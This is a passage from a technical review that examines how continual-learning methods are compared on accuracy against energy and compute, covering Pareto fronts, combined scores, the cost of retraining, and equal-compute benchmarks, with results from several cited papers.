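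A method can reach the front simply because the authors left out a cheaper rival. Wang, Gunnarsson and Hai (2025), in *An Attention-Based Feature Memory Design for Energy-Efficient Continual Learning*, compared their neural network, AttenMLP, with nine other methods on streams of sensor data about insects. One of the nine was LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees. These are the results for a stream with abrupt changes, with energy in kilojoules:

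| Method | Energy (kJ) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 3.17 | 65.6% |
| AttenMLP | 6.88 | 65.3% |
| TabR | 6.98 | 69.1% |

Wang and colleagues report that LightGBM dominates AttenMLP here and on a second stream with gradual changes, but that AttenMLP is on the front in both cases once LightGBM is excluded. Excluding it is fair for someone who needs a neural network, but not for someone who only wants accurate predictions at low cost.

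Even if LightGBM is left out, AttenMLP is on the front for the first stream only because it used 1.5% less energy than TabR, which is almost 4 points more accurate. The figures come from CodeCarbon and a single random seed, so the 1.5% difference could easily be noise.

Simple baselines are also important when plotting more elaborate systems. *AI Agents That Matter* found that complex agents were no more accurate than its simple baselines, although some cost orders of magnitude more. Without the baselines, the plot would still have had a Pareto front, made up entirely of complex agents.

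Copying time, energy or emissions figures from other papers can also change the front, because those papers may have used other machines or counted different things. Suppose the paper on D multiplied its energy by a PUE of 1.52 and the paper on E did not. D would then appear at 6.1 kWh and E at 5, so E would seem to use less energy than D and would join the front. Authors who have to use published figures should mark those points differently and leave them out when working out the front.

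### Combining accuracy and energy in one score

Some authors replace the plot with a single number, so that they can rank every method. Trinci, Magistri and colleagues (2024), in *How green is continual learning, really?*, ranked continual-learning methods with a version of NetScore, an earlier score that combined accuracy with parameter and operation counts. Their version uses energy instead:

Energy NetScore = 20 × log₁₀(accuracy^a ÷ energy^b)

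Accuracy is in per cent and energy in kilowatt-hours. The exponents a and b set the weights of accuracy and energy, and Trinci and colleagues took their values, a = 2 and b = 0.125, from earlier work. With these values, cutting energy use to a tenth adds 20 × 0.125 = 2.5 points. Raising accuracy by 15.5% in relative terms, for example from 60% to 69.3%, also adds 2.5 points.

The choice of b decides which of the five invented methods wins:

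| Method | b = 0.5 | b = 0.125 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **79.13** | 76.88 | 76.18 |
| B | 76.97 | **76.97** | 76.97 |
| C | 76.08 | 76.67 | 76.85 |
| D | 71.36 | 75.87 | **77.26** |
| E | 70.29 | 75.53 | 77.14 |

C and E can't win at any positive weight, because the method that dominates each of them always scores higher. The weight therefore determines which method on the front wins. B wins for any b between about 0.034 and 0.141. The published value of 0.125 is close to the upper limit, so weighting energy slightly more would make A win.

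Even with b fixed at 0.125, B leads A by less than 0.1 points, and a 9% error in one of the energy readings could reverse their order. The score also requires no minimum accuracy, so a model that is right only half the time would tie with B if its training used a quarter of a watt-hour.

Other scores combine accuracy and energy differently and can pick different winners from the same data. Li and colleagues applied five scores to the base versions of their three classifiers:

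| Score | EfficientNet | SwinTransformer | GcViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ÷ energy | **0.96** | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Sustainability Index | **0.98** | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Sustainable AI Metric | −674.52 | 11.41 | **13.32** |
| F-measure on Sustainability | 36.82 | **39.20** | 26.58 |
| Area under Sustainability Curve | 65.02 | **77.72** | 77.02 |

Each classifier ranks first on at least one score. The first two scores always rank the classifiers in the same order, because the Sustainability Index is the square root of the accuracy-to-energy ratio.

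The Sustainable AI Metric raises accuracy to a power and divides it by the logarithm of energy. If energy is in kilowatt-hours, the logarithm is negative below 1 kWh and close to zero just above it, so the ranking depends on the unit. The published values don't match the printed formula, which would rank SwinTransformer first with energy in kilowatt-hours and GcViT first in watt-hours.

Li and colleagues proposed the last two scores. The F-measure on Sustainability converts the energy w into a number between 0 and 1, e^(−αw), and takes its harmonic mean with the accuracy. The harmonic mean is low when either number is low, so 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. Users have to choose the constant α, which controls how fast the score falls as energy rises. The base GcViT scores 26.58 in one table and 40.07 in another with the same energy and accuracy, perhaps because α was different.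 The higher score would put it above SwinTransformer, which scores 39.20.

The Area under Sustainability Curve is the area under a plot of accuracy against energy use during training, calculated by adding up slices. GcViT scores highest with 10 or 50 slices, and SwinTransformer scores highest with 100 or 500. More slices should only make the area more precise, so the fall in SwinTransformer's score from 0.79 with 100 slices to 0.22 with 500 suggests a problem with the calculation. Li and colleagues, however, say that using more slices makes the score favour lighter models.

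The ranking can also change with the measure of accuracy. In a test on street scenes, MobileNet had the largest area when accuracy meant the share of pixels labelled correctly, but PSANet did when it meant the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Li and colleagues accept that rankings depend on the user's goals.

### Scores that depend on the other methods

Another kind of score measures how far each method is from an ideal point with perfect accuracy and the lowest possible energy use. Wang and colleagues use this formula:

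Efficiency = 1 − √((1 − P)² + Ẽ²) ÷ √2

P is the accuracy, between 0 and 1. Ẽ is the energy, rescaled so that the method that uses the least energy in the comparison gets 0 and the one that uses the most gets 1. Each method's score therefore depends on which other methods are in the comparison.

On the stream with gradual changes, TabR scored 0.7089 and AttenMLP 0.7053. When Wang and colleagues removed LightGBM, AttenMLP rose to 0.7480 and TabR to 0.7436, so their order reversed even though neither method's accuracy or energy had changed.

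An author could exploit this by adding an inefficient method to the comparison. Suppose the added method, G, uses 50 kWh and reaches 85% accuracy. B is nearly as accurate with a fiftieth of the energy, and D dominates G. The table gives each method's distance from the ideal point, with accuracy and energy both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Smaller distances are better.

| Method | Without G | With G |
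|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | **0.35** | 0.33 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.78 | **0.07** |
| E | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| G | – | 1.01 |

Adding G moves D into first place ahead of B, because 4 kWh looks small next to 50. Even E, which D dominates, now ranks above B. The original methods' positions on the front don't change, and neither do their NetScores, which depend only on each method's own figures. Fixing the rescaling limits before the experiment would also prevent the problem.

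### Fronts or scores?

The main complaint about Pareto fronts is that they give little help with methods that aren't on them. *Smart but Costly?* (Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and two others. It argues that nobody can compare two methods on the front without a formula that combines the two measures, and that a method can reach the front by being extremely good on one measure, even if it is very poor on the other.

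CIRC and OTER are two ratings, each from 1 to 5, that combine accuracy and energy efficiency. Both were tested on 22 language models for programming. CIRC draws five circles of increasing size around the ideal point on the plot and rates each model by the smallest circle that contains it. OTER fits a curve showing the accuracy to expect at each level of energy efficiency and rates each model by how far above or below the curve it falls. OTER doesn't assume a fixed trade-off between energy and accuracy, but its curve depends on which models are compared, as does CIRC's rescaling.

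Sudhi and colleagues take up this complaint and apply CIRC to their 26 medical versions. CIRC gives the original Qwen3-4B a rating of 4, the same as Llama-3.1-8B, which only narrowly dominates it. This is an advantage because a reader who looked only at the Pareto front would have rejected Qwen3-4B, even though it was practically as good.

Another of their examples is less convincing. They say the front makes it hard to compare the original Qwen3-1.7B with the original Llama-3.2-3B. But Llama-3.2-3B used slightly less energy and was 6 points more accurate, so it dominates Qwen3-1.7B and no score is needed to compare them.

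Defenders of fronts reply that a score hides a value judgement. CIRC, for example, gives equal weight to the full range of accuracies and the full range of energies. In the medical study, accuracy ran from 24.9% to 81.0%, and energy from 0.012 to 0.089 kWh for thousands of questions. Going from the worst accuracy to the best therefore improves the rating as much as saving 0.077 kWh, about what a 10-watt bulb uses in eight hours.

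Two of the models get the same rating, 2, though few people choosing a medical model would consider them equally good. One is the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, the most accurate version at 81.0%. The other is the original Gemma-3-270M, whose 24.9% accuracy is about what guessing would achieve on questions that mostly have four options.

Sudhi and colleagues also tried weighting accuracy at 70% and energy at 30%, and the reverse. The middle ratings stayed largely the same, but small models moved up when energy counted more, and large models moved up when accuracy counted more. A rating may therefore be good enough for a rough first sorting, but it isn't enough to choose between a small model and a large one.

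With a front, readers make that choice themselves. Krishnamachari considers this an advantage because readers can apply their own limits on energy or accuracy. Authors can address most of the complaint about dominated methods without choosing weights, by reporting how far each one falls behind. For example, C uses 20% more energy than B and is half a point less accurate, and Qwen3-4B uses about 5% more than Llama-3.1-8B and is one point less accurate. Readers can see from these gaps that C and Qwen3-4B are close alternatives. If authors also want a score, they should show which method scores best across a range of weights.

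### Do rankings change when carbon counts?

Santosh, Baride and Rizk (2026) conclude in *AI-CARE* that counting carbon changes the ranking of models. AI-CARE is a reporting tool that records energy, converts it to carbon, plots accuracy against carbon on a logarithmic axis and calculates a combined score. They used it on several kinds of image classifier and five datasets, from handwritten digits to a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

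On the simplest datasets, small models scored best, because larger ones added little accuracy and emitted more. On the harder datasets, larger models gained some accuracy but emitted disproportionately more. For example, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, deeper networks were only marginally more accurate than compact ones but emitted several times as much.

The combined score rescales accuracy and carbon to run from 0 to 1 across the models compared, then gives each a weight of one half. Such a score almost always changes the ranking, unless the most accurate models also emit the least carbon. The five invented methods rank D, E, B, C, A by accuracy and B, C, D, A, E by the AI-CARE formula. It is more useful to know how far real models move and whether the order holds at other weights, but Santosh and colleagues present their scores in charts without a table of ranks,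 so readers can't easily check.

Santosh and colleagues calculated emissions by multiplying all energy figures by the same 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, so ranking by energy instead would give an identical order, with the same changes.

The experiment may have put large models at a disadvantage. Santosh and colleagues trained every model for only ten epochs with the same learning rate and batch size, explaining that they wanted to show relative trade-offs, not the best possible accuracy. But large models may need more epochs or different settings to reach their best accuracy, so the small accuracy gains of the higher-emission models could partly reflect unfinished training. Plotting each model's accuracy at several training lengths would show whether this happened.

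The carbon axis probably has the wrong unit as well. It extends to about 1,000 kg, which at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour would mean 2,500 kWh, enough to run a 300 W GPU continuously for almost a year. Ten epochs on datasets this small should take a tiny fraction of that, so the figures are more likely to be in grams. The mistake wouldn't affect the rankings, but anyone who copied the numbers into another plot would overstate these models' emissions by a factor of 1,000.

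## Does continual learning use less compute and energy than retraining?

Continual learning usually uses much less compute and energy than retraining a model on all the data every time a new batch arrives. But many methods use about as much as training once after all the data has arrived, or more. The methods that save the most do very little training and rely on a model already trained on a much larger dataset.

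### The cost of retraining after every batch

Suppose that data arrive in K equal batches and that one training run on the full dataset costs C. After batch t, joint retraining uses a fraction t/K of the full dataset and costs tC/K. Adding up all K runs gives:

C/K × (1 + 2 + … + K) = C × (K + 1)/2

Retraining on all the data so far after each equal-sized batch takes as much compute as 5.5 full runs for ten batches and 50.5 for 100. Fine-tuning on only the new batch each time takes the compute of one full run in total, however many batches there are.

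The formula assumes that every run makes the same number of passes through its data and that compute is proportional to the number of examples. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption for energy on a fixed machine, with a small extra amount for each training step. Measured times are consistent with these assumptions. In *Adapting to Change* (2025), a study of models that predict building temperatures, update times rose steadily for methods that reuse all old data and stayed flat for methods that store a fixed amount of it.

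Unequal batches change the result. If the first batch holds half of the data and ten later ones hold 5% each, retraining after every batch takes as much compute as 8.25 full runs. Retraining less often takes far less compute. With ten equal batches, retraining only after the fifth and the tenth takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 full runs, but the model is out of date in between.

### What each kind of method adds

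Running an example forward through a network takes roughly one unit of computation. Training adds a backward pass of about two units, one to carry the error back through the layers and one to work out how each parameter should change. Ordinary training therefore takes about three units per example. The table gives rough counts for the main families of continual-learning methods.

| Family | How it limits forgetting | Units per example |
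|---|---|---|
| Replay | Trains on stored old examples along with new ones | 3, but with more examples |
| Distillation | Keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's | 4 |
| Growing networks | Adds a network or module for each batch | Rises with each batch |
| Prompts | Learns small extra inputs for an unchanged pre-trained model | 3 |
| Adapters | Learns small extra layers inside an unchanged pre-trained model | 2 |
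| Frozen features | Fits a simple classifier to the outputs of an unchanged pre-trained model | 1, in a single pass |

The cost of replay depends on how much old data the method stores. If it keeps a share s of every batch and trains on all of the stored examples each time, the total is:

C × (1 + s(K − 1)/2)

If data arrives in ten equal batches, storing 4% of it and replaying the stored examples with each new batch takes as much compute as 1.18 full training runs. Storing and replaying everything takes 5.5 runs, the same as retraining on all the data so far each time a batch arrives. *Hypnos* (2026) reports that on small devices, reading stored examples from memory can use far more energy than the arithmetic. Some methods keep the total amount of training fixed and replace some new examples with old ones, which adds no computation but leaves less of it for the new data.

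Distillation takes an extra forward pass per example to get the old model's output. Regularisation, which penalises changes to important parameters, needs little memory, but *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025) notes that estimating which parameters are important takes extra computation.

Growing networks can take a lot of compute to train. If a method adds a whole network for each batch and keeps the earlier ones fixed, an example from the tenth batch needs a forward pass through ten networks and a backward pass through one. That is 12 units of compute, counting a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two.

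Prompt methods train very few parameters but, as with LoRA, this saves little computation because it removes only the work of updating the model's own parameters. Most also add a second forward pass to choose which prompts to use. *One-stage Prompt-based Continual Learning* (2024) instead chooses prompts using information from a middle layer, which roughly halves the computation needed to classify an image.

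Adapters avoid the second pass in training, but a method that adds one for every batch may have to run them all when someone uses the model. In *CKAA* (2025), for example, the compute needed to train the adapters on each example stays constant as batches arrive, but the compute needed to classify an image rises.

### ImageNet in ten steps

In *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?*, Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023) compared methods that learn the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset in ten batches of 100. All of them used ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier. The researchers measured compute by counting updates, where one update is a backward pass for one image. They also trained an offline model once on all the data.

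| Method | Family | Updates (millions) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | – | 115 | 89.1% |
| REMIND | Replay of compressed features | 59 | 79.4% |
| iCaRL | Replay and distillation | 80 | 44.0% |
| BiC | Replay and distillation | 120 | 73.2% |
| WA | Replay and distillation | 133 | 81.1% |
| DER | Replay and growing network | 213 | 82.9% |

A prediction counts as accurate here if the correct class is among the model's top five guesses. The DER result is for the version that keeps all its networks at full size.

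Harun and colleagues conclude that several methods defeat one of the main purposes of continual learning because they use at least as much computation as the offline model. But the offline model trains only once, after all the data have arrived. Someone who needs an up-to-date model after each batch would have to retrain ten times, which would take 5.5 × 115 ≈ 634 million updates. Even DER, which needs almost twice as many updates as training offline once, needs only about a third as many as retraining after each batch.

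The counts for the continual methods also leave out the first batch. Leaving it out of the count for repeated retraining too would lower that count only slightly, from 634 million to about 623 million.

Much of the variation between methods comes from how long their developers chose to train. One pass through the new images and 20,000 stored ones at each of the nine later steps covers about 1.33 million images in total. Dividing the published image counts by this total gives 60 passes for iCaRL, 90 for BiC, 100 for WA and 160 for DER, compared with 90 for offline training. With a shorter schedule, WA might therefore have used less computation than the offline model, but its accuracy might also have been lower.

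The amount of work per update also varies between methods. iCaRL, BiC and WA need an extra forward pass for distillation, and DER runs every image through all of its earlier networks. By the rough unit count above, DER uses an average of eight units per example over the nine steps, compared with three for an ordinary update. Its 213 million updates would then equal about 570 million ordinary ones, only 9% less than retraining every time.

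REMIND needed about half as many updates as one offline run, but its accuracy was almost ten points lower. Each update also took less computation than an ordinary one because REMIND freezes the early layers after the first batch. Harun and colleagues ran only REMIND themselves and took the other methods' figures from the original papers. Two of the team, Hayes and Kanan, had helped develop REMIND.

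### Measured energy

Trinci and colleagues measured energy with CodeCarbon rather than counting updates, and ran everything on one computer with an RTX 3060 GPU. Every method started from the same ViT-B/16, an image model with about 80 million parameters, already trained on a large set of labelled images. When a method trained on a batch, it made 20 passes through the data. Joint training started again on all the data after every batch.

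The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes split into ten batches. The last two columns compare each method's energy use with fine-tuning's, first as measured and then as predicted from the rough unit count.

| Method | Accuracy | Energy (kWh) | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint retraining | 92.45% | 5.80 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.09% | 1.07 | 1 | 1 |
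| iCaRL (replay, distillation) | 80.55% | 1.61 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| MEMO (replay, growing network) | 78.90% | 0.77 | 0.7 | – |
| L2P (prompts) | 84.78% | 1.26 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| DualPrompt (prompts) | 83.18% | 1.16 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| CODA-Prompt (prompts) | 85.73% | 1.48 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| EASE (adapters) | 87.11% | 0.79 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| RanPAC (frozen features) | 90.69% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| SimpleCIL (frozen features) | 76.12% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

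The predictions are close for most methods, so the energy differences come mainly from how many times each method passes data through the model. SimpleCIL runs each image forward once and stores the average output for each class, which takes one unit per image, compared with 60 for 20 rounds of ordinary training. RanPAC trains adapters on the first batch only, then freezes the model and updates a simple classifier. The prompt methods use somewhat more energy than predicted, probably because the prompts add computation.

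Three methods were on the Pareto front: SimpleCIL, RanPAC and joint retraining. RanPAC was more accurate than every other continual method and used less energy than all of them except SimpleCIL. It used about a fiftieth as much energy as repeated joint retraining and was 1.8 points less accurate. CodeCarbon's usual errors are too small to explain these differences in energy.

#### Against a single final run

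Trinci and colleagues did not report the energy of one joint run at the end, but their results allow an estimate. The measured ratio of joint retraining to fine-tuning is close to the formula's value (in parentheses) on every test: 5.4 (5.5) on CIFAR-100, 5.5 (5.5) on the image set ImageNet-R with ten batches, 10.1 (10.5) on ImageNet-R with 20 batches, and 3.3 (3.5) on a test with six batches. Dividing the 5.80 kWh by 5.5 gives about 1.05 kWh for the last joint run on CIFAR-100.

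That is less than iCaRL or any of the three prompt methods used, and the joint model was 7 to 12 points more accurate. Retraining twice, after the fifth and tenth batches, would have taken about 1.6 kWh, the same as iCaRL. So these four methods save energy only if the model must be updated often. EASE and MEMO still used about a quarter less energy than the final run, and RanPAC used about a ninth as much.

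Methods that don't replay old data have a larger energy advantage when updates are more frequent. When Trinci and colleagues split the same ImageNet-R images into 20 batches instead of ten, the energy used by joint retraining rose from 2.88 to 5.53 kWh and by iCaRL from 1.15 to 1.76 kWh. L2P barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.64 kWh. The final joint run alone would use about 0.5 kWh in either case, still less than L2P.

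The two ImageNet-R tests also show roughly how noisy the accuracies are. The last joint run trains on the same images in both tests, so its accuracy should be about the same, but it was 85.2% with ten batches and 82.7% with 20. Differences of two or three points between other methods may therefore be noise.

#### When new data look different

Frozen features work best when the pre-trained model already suits the new data. Trinci and colleagues tested this with DN4IL, a dataset in which each batch contains a different kind of image, such as quick sketches or infographics.

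| Method | Accuracy | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint retraining | 76.0% | 4.78 |
| RanPAC | 67.9% | 0.20 |
| iCaRL | 66.3% | 2.64 |
| SimpleCIL | 58.0% | 0.03 |
| EASE | 50.7% | 1.05 |
| CODA-Prompt | 41.0% | 1.96 |

RanPAC trailed joint retraining by 8.2 points here, compared with 1.8 on CIFAR-100. It was only 1.6 points ahead of iCaRL, which keeps adapting the whole model. The paper's text gives RanPAC's gap to joint retraining as 10 points, up from 5 on ImageNet-R with ten batches, but the tables give 8.2 and 7.2, so changing the kind of image hurt RanPAC less than the text suggests. It hurt the prompt methods far more, and their accuracies were about 40%.

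Even ImageNet-R is a fairly easy test for a frozen model. It consists of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of 200 classes from ImageNet-1K, and the ViT had already trained on photographs of those classes. Frozen features could do much worse on data unlike anything in the original training data, such as readings from a new kind of medical scanner.

These energy figures exclude pre-training. That doesn't affect the comparison between methods in this study, since all of them, including joint retraining, started from the same model. But RanPAC's 0.12 kWh covers only the adaptation of an existing model, so comparing it with the ImageNet results of Harun and colleagues, whose offline model started from random parameters, would be misleading. When thousands of people reuse a pre-trained model, each one's share of its energy may be tiny, but a company that trains a model just so that it can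 later add to it using little energy should count the full amount.

### Energy spent on using the model

A method that saves energy in training can lose it again if each use of the model costs more. The number of requests at which this happens is:

Break-even requests = training energy saved ÷ extra energy per request

iCaRL and SimpleCIL produce models that cost the same to use as a jointly trained one, so their savings are permanent. RanPAC adds a small amount because it expands the model's output into a much longer list of numbers before classifying it. Prompt methods use roughly twice as much energy per request because of their second forward pass. EASE runs the image through the model once for every adapter, so its cost per request grows with each batch.

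On ImageNet-R, Trinci and colleagues found that RanPAC could answer more than 10 million requests before it lost its advantage over repeated joint retraining. The prompt methods lost their advantage after fewer requests, and EASE lost its advantage after by far the fewest.

These break-even points also depend on the baseline. With ten batches, RanPAC saved 2.81 kWh compared with repeated retraining, but it would have saved only about 0.45 kWh compared with one final joint run. It would therefore break even after about a sixth as many requests. L2P's training used more energy than that final run, so L2P would have saved nothing.

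For the methods that need the least energy to train, even moderate use can take more energy than training. Trinci and colleagues recalculated their Energy NetScore with 10,000 requests after every batch. SimpleCIL's score fell by about 2.5 points, which corresponds to a tenfold rise in energy, so answering the requests took roughly nine times as much energy as training.

They measured energy per request by sending one image at a time. Processing many together, as a busy service would, delays the break-even point.

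### Keeping more of the old data

Many continual-learning studies let a method store only a small part of the old data, such as 20 images per class. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue that this limit rarely makes sense, because storage is much cheaper than computing. They put the price of a cloud server with eight A100 GPUs at over $30 an hour, and the price of a terabyte of storage at less than $25 a month.

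They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-100 in ten batches, varying how much old data they stored. The table compares replay, which continues from the old model, with training a new model from scratch on the same stored and new images. The compute figures come from the replay formula above and assume equally long training for every batch.

| Old data stored | Cost (full runs) | Replay accuracy | From-scratch accuracy |
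|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.2 | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 2.8 | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 60% | 3.7 | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 75.7% | 78.9% |

Storing more images greatly improved accuracy but lengthened training. Replay was one to three points more accurate than training from scratch when storage was limited, but about three points less accurate when most of the old data was available. At equal training length, both methods used the same amount of compute, so replay saves compute over full retraining by leaving out old data, not by reusing the old model.

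Cho and colleagues explain the reversal as a loss of plasticity, meaning a trained model becomes worse at learning new things. Their method partly restores plasticity by pulling less important parameters back towards their earlier values and then averaging the model's parameters during training. It reached 74.5% with 40% of the data stored, with almost no extra compute.

More elaborate methods are worth the extra compute mainly when storage is very limited. FOSTER, which temporarily doubles the network, reached 66.2% accuracy with 4% of the data stored, compared with 48.6% for replay. With 80% stored, the gap narrowed to 77.3% against 75.7%, although FOSTER took four to five times as long to train.

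#### Making the old model save time

Reusing an old model can save computation. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) kept all the old data and asked how much sooner an old model, trained further, could match one trained from scratch. In their main test, a ResNet-18 already trained on 70 of CIFAR-100's classes had to learn the other 30.

Simply continuing to train the old model on all 100 classes did not work. It never reached the from-scratch model's accuracy of 65.9%. They then made four changes:

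- shrinking the old parameters and adding a little random noise, which makes the model easier to change
- adding a penalty that keeps the parameters close to their starting values
- choosing very easy and very hard old examples less often
- lowering the learning rate over a quarter of the usual number of steps

The table shows how much faster each model reached 65.9% than ordinary training from scratch.

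| Training | First three changes | All four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing from the old model | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| Starting from scratch | 1.5× | Not reached |

Most of the speed-up from the first three changes did not depend on having an old model, since training from scratch also became 1.5 times as fast. The old model mattered much more with the short schedule. Training that used the old model still reached 68.3%, while training from scratch reached only 63.7%.

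Verwimp and colleagues summarise their results as a reduction in training steps of up to 2.7 times, although some individual tests gave more. They don't count time or energy, and they exclude the steps used to train the old model, which is reasonable for someone who already has that model.

Because this approach trains on all the old data each time, each retraining still takes more compute than the last. Retraining from scratch after each of ten equal batches would take as much compute as 5.5 full runs. If this approach cut the compute for each retraining by a factor of 2.7, the total would be about 2 full runs. In a test with ten small additions, the speed-up grew as more classes arrived, so the total could be lower. The speed-up would still have to more than double from 2.7 to match the compute of one run at the end.

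### Language models

Savings matter most for large language models, where a full training run can cost millions of dollars. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a test from 114 monthly collections of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first month and updated it with each later one. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart.

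Li and colleagues' best approach for general web text split each month's training equally between new and old pages, and gradually lowered the peak learning rate over the years. It used 440 billion tokens and roughly matched the seven separate models, which used 1,160 billion between them. They report this as 2.6 times less computation.

The saving depends on how often the models would otherwise be retrained. The last of the seven models used 220 billion tokens. Training a new model every month, with training budgets growing in the same way, would have used about 18,800 billion tokens in total.

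| Alternative | Tokens (billions) | Cost of continual training in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One training run at the end | 220 | 2 times as much |
| Seven runs, about every two years | 1,160 | 2.6 times less |
| A new run every month | About 18,800 | 43 times less |

The continual model predicted current web pages better partly because it is updated every month, while the separate models are up to two years old. When trained on the same 220 billion tokens as the final model trained from scratch, the continual model predicted older pages less well, so it needed the larger token budget to match that model.

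Continual learning also didn't match retraining on every test. On 22 general language tests, it averaged 49.3%, compared with 50.6% for the latest separate model. It was also worse at predicting documentation for NumPy, an old and stable programming library. Replaying old data hurt performance on PyTorch, a newer library, because many of the old pages dated from before its release. The best mix of old and new data therefore depends on what the model is for.

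Comparing methods by token count favours those that use more memory and time per token. Li and colleagues also tested two such methods, distillation and regularisation, and gave them the same number of tokens as the others. Neither reduced forgetting as much as replay, so correcting for the extra time would only strengthen the case for replay.

Choosing how much old data to replay is partly a choice about how much compute to use. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained language models on up to five languages in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. Learning was more stable when old data made up a larger share of each training batch. Adding replay was sometimes a better use of compute than increasing the model's size, which would also increase the compute needed every time someone used the model.

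### Retraining less often

Without adopting continual learning, an organisation that retrains on everything after every batch can save energy by retraining less often or on less data. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) used CodeCarbon to measure the energy use of both options in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict failures of disks and computing jobs in data centres, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

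Retraining on a fixed amount of recent data used up to 25% less energy than retraining on the full history. It was as accurate or slightly better on two of the three datasets, and lost at most 1.5 points on the third. The saving would have grown over a longer period, since the full history keeps getting larger.

They also tried retraining only when a statistical test found that the data had changed. The table compares the best version of this with retraining on a fixed schedule, using recent data in both cases.

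| Dataset | Fixed schedule (kJ) | Only after a detected change (kJ) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba jobs, 1 month | 191.3 | 106.9 | 44% |
| Google jobs, 2 weeks | 427.0 | 393.7 | 8% |
| Backblaze disks, 6 months | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6% |

The tests themselves used less than 4% of the energy, but choosing the wrong one could remove the benefit. On the Google data, two of them signalled a change so often that energy use was higher than with daily retraining. On the Alibaba data, another never signalled a change, and the model was at least 4% less accurate than with the other approaches. The savings in the table are for the best test on each dataset, which a user would not know in advance.

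Chavan, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Industrial Continual Learning Scenarios*, had earlier called for continual-learning studies to report energy as well as accuracy. According to Trinci and colleagues, Chavan's group recommends combining the two approaches in industry, with low-energy updates while the model performs acceptably and full retraining when it no longer does. On CIFAR-100, for example, RanPAC's ten updates and one final joint run would take about 1.2 kWh, roughly a fifth of the energy of retraining after every batch, and would produce the same jointly trained model.

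A similar question arises when a company wants to adapt one model to many places instead of training a new one for each. Saffar, Boisbunon and Bothe (2026), in *Domain Adaptation Under Wireless Network Constraints*, give a formula for the number of places at which adaptation starts to save energy:

N = energy to train the first model ÷ (energy to train a new model − energy to adapt the old one)

If training the first model takes 5 kWh, training a new model for each place takes 2 kWh and adapting the first model takes 1.5 kWh per place, adaptation saves energy overall after ten places. If adapting takes as much energy as training a new model, it never saves energy. The formula counts all the energy used to train the first model as part of adaptation. If the company needs that model anyway, adaptation saves energy from the first new place.

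Saffar and colleagues gave every method the same time for tuning and training, which makes the methods' energy use similar by design. Their experiments therefore don't show whether continual learning uses less compute and energy than retraining. A fairer test would measure how much energy each method needs to reach the same accuracy.

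## Which continual-learning methods win when all get the same compute?

Plain replay, which trains on stored examples and does nothing else to prevent forgetting, is hard to beat when every method gets the same amount of training and can keep all the old data. A few newer methods have beaten it by two or three percentage points with about the same compute. Plain replay does much worse when methods can store only a few old examples.

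In most continual-learning papers, each method trains for as long as its developers choose. When all methods get the same compute, one that uses some of it for distillation, or for choosing which examples to replay, has less left for training.

### A fixed amount of training at each step

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) compares methods under equal compute, in experiments that took more than 1,500 GPU-hours. New data arrive in steps, and at each step every method gets the same compute budget for updating its model. Methods may store all the data they have seen, but the budget is usually too small to train on all of it.

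The budget is a number of iterations, each of which updates the model once on a batch of 1,500 images. All methods started from an image classifier, ResNet50, that had already trained on ImageNet-1K. They learned from three streams of images, each split into 20 steps:

| Stream | New images per step | Order | In storage at the start | Iterations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, shuffled | 60,000 | Random | 1.2 million | 400 |
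| ImageNet, by class | 60,000 | 50 new classes at a time | 1.2 million | 400 |
| Landmarks | 29,000 | By upload date | None | 100 |

On the ImageNet streams, 400 iterations cover 600,000 images, which is 40% of the 1.5 million images stored after five steps and 25% of the 2.4 million stored after 20.

A method that does more work per image gets fewer iterations. These are the allowances for the ImageNet streams:

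| Method | Extra work | Iterations per step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | None | 400 |
| Last-layer correction | Almost none | 400 |
| Distillation | A forward pass through the old model | 267 |
| Costly sample selection | Forward passes on three candidates for each image used | 200 |

We can check these numbers with the rough unit count from the previous section, which assigns three units per image to ordinary training and one to a forward pass. Costly selection adds three forward passes, which doubles the work and halves the iterations to 200, as in the table. Distillation adds one forward pass, so it should get three-quarters of the iterations, or 300. It got 11% fewer than that because Prabhu and colleagues count a forward pass as a third of an iteration for sample selection but as half for distillation.

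### Plain replay against older methods

The table compares plain replay with one of the best distillation methods, using accuracy averaged over all 20 steps.

| Stream | Plain replay | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, shuffled | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet, by class | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Landmarks | 35.7% | 26.4% |

Distillation ran for fewer iterations, which might explain the gaps of about one point on the ImageNet streams, but the gap of more than nine points on landmarks is far too large to explain this way.

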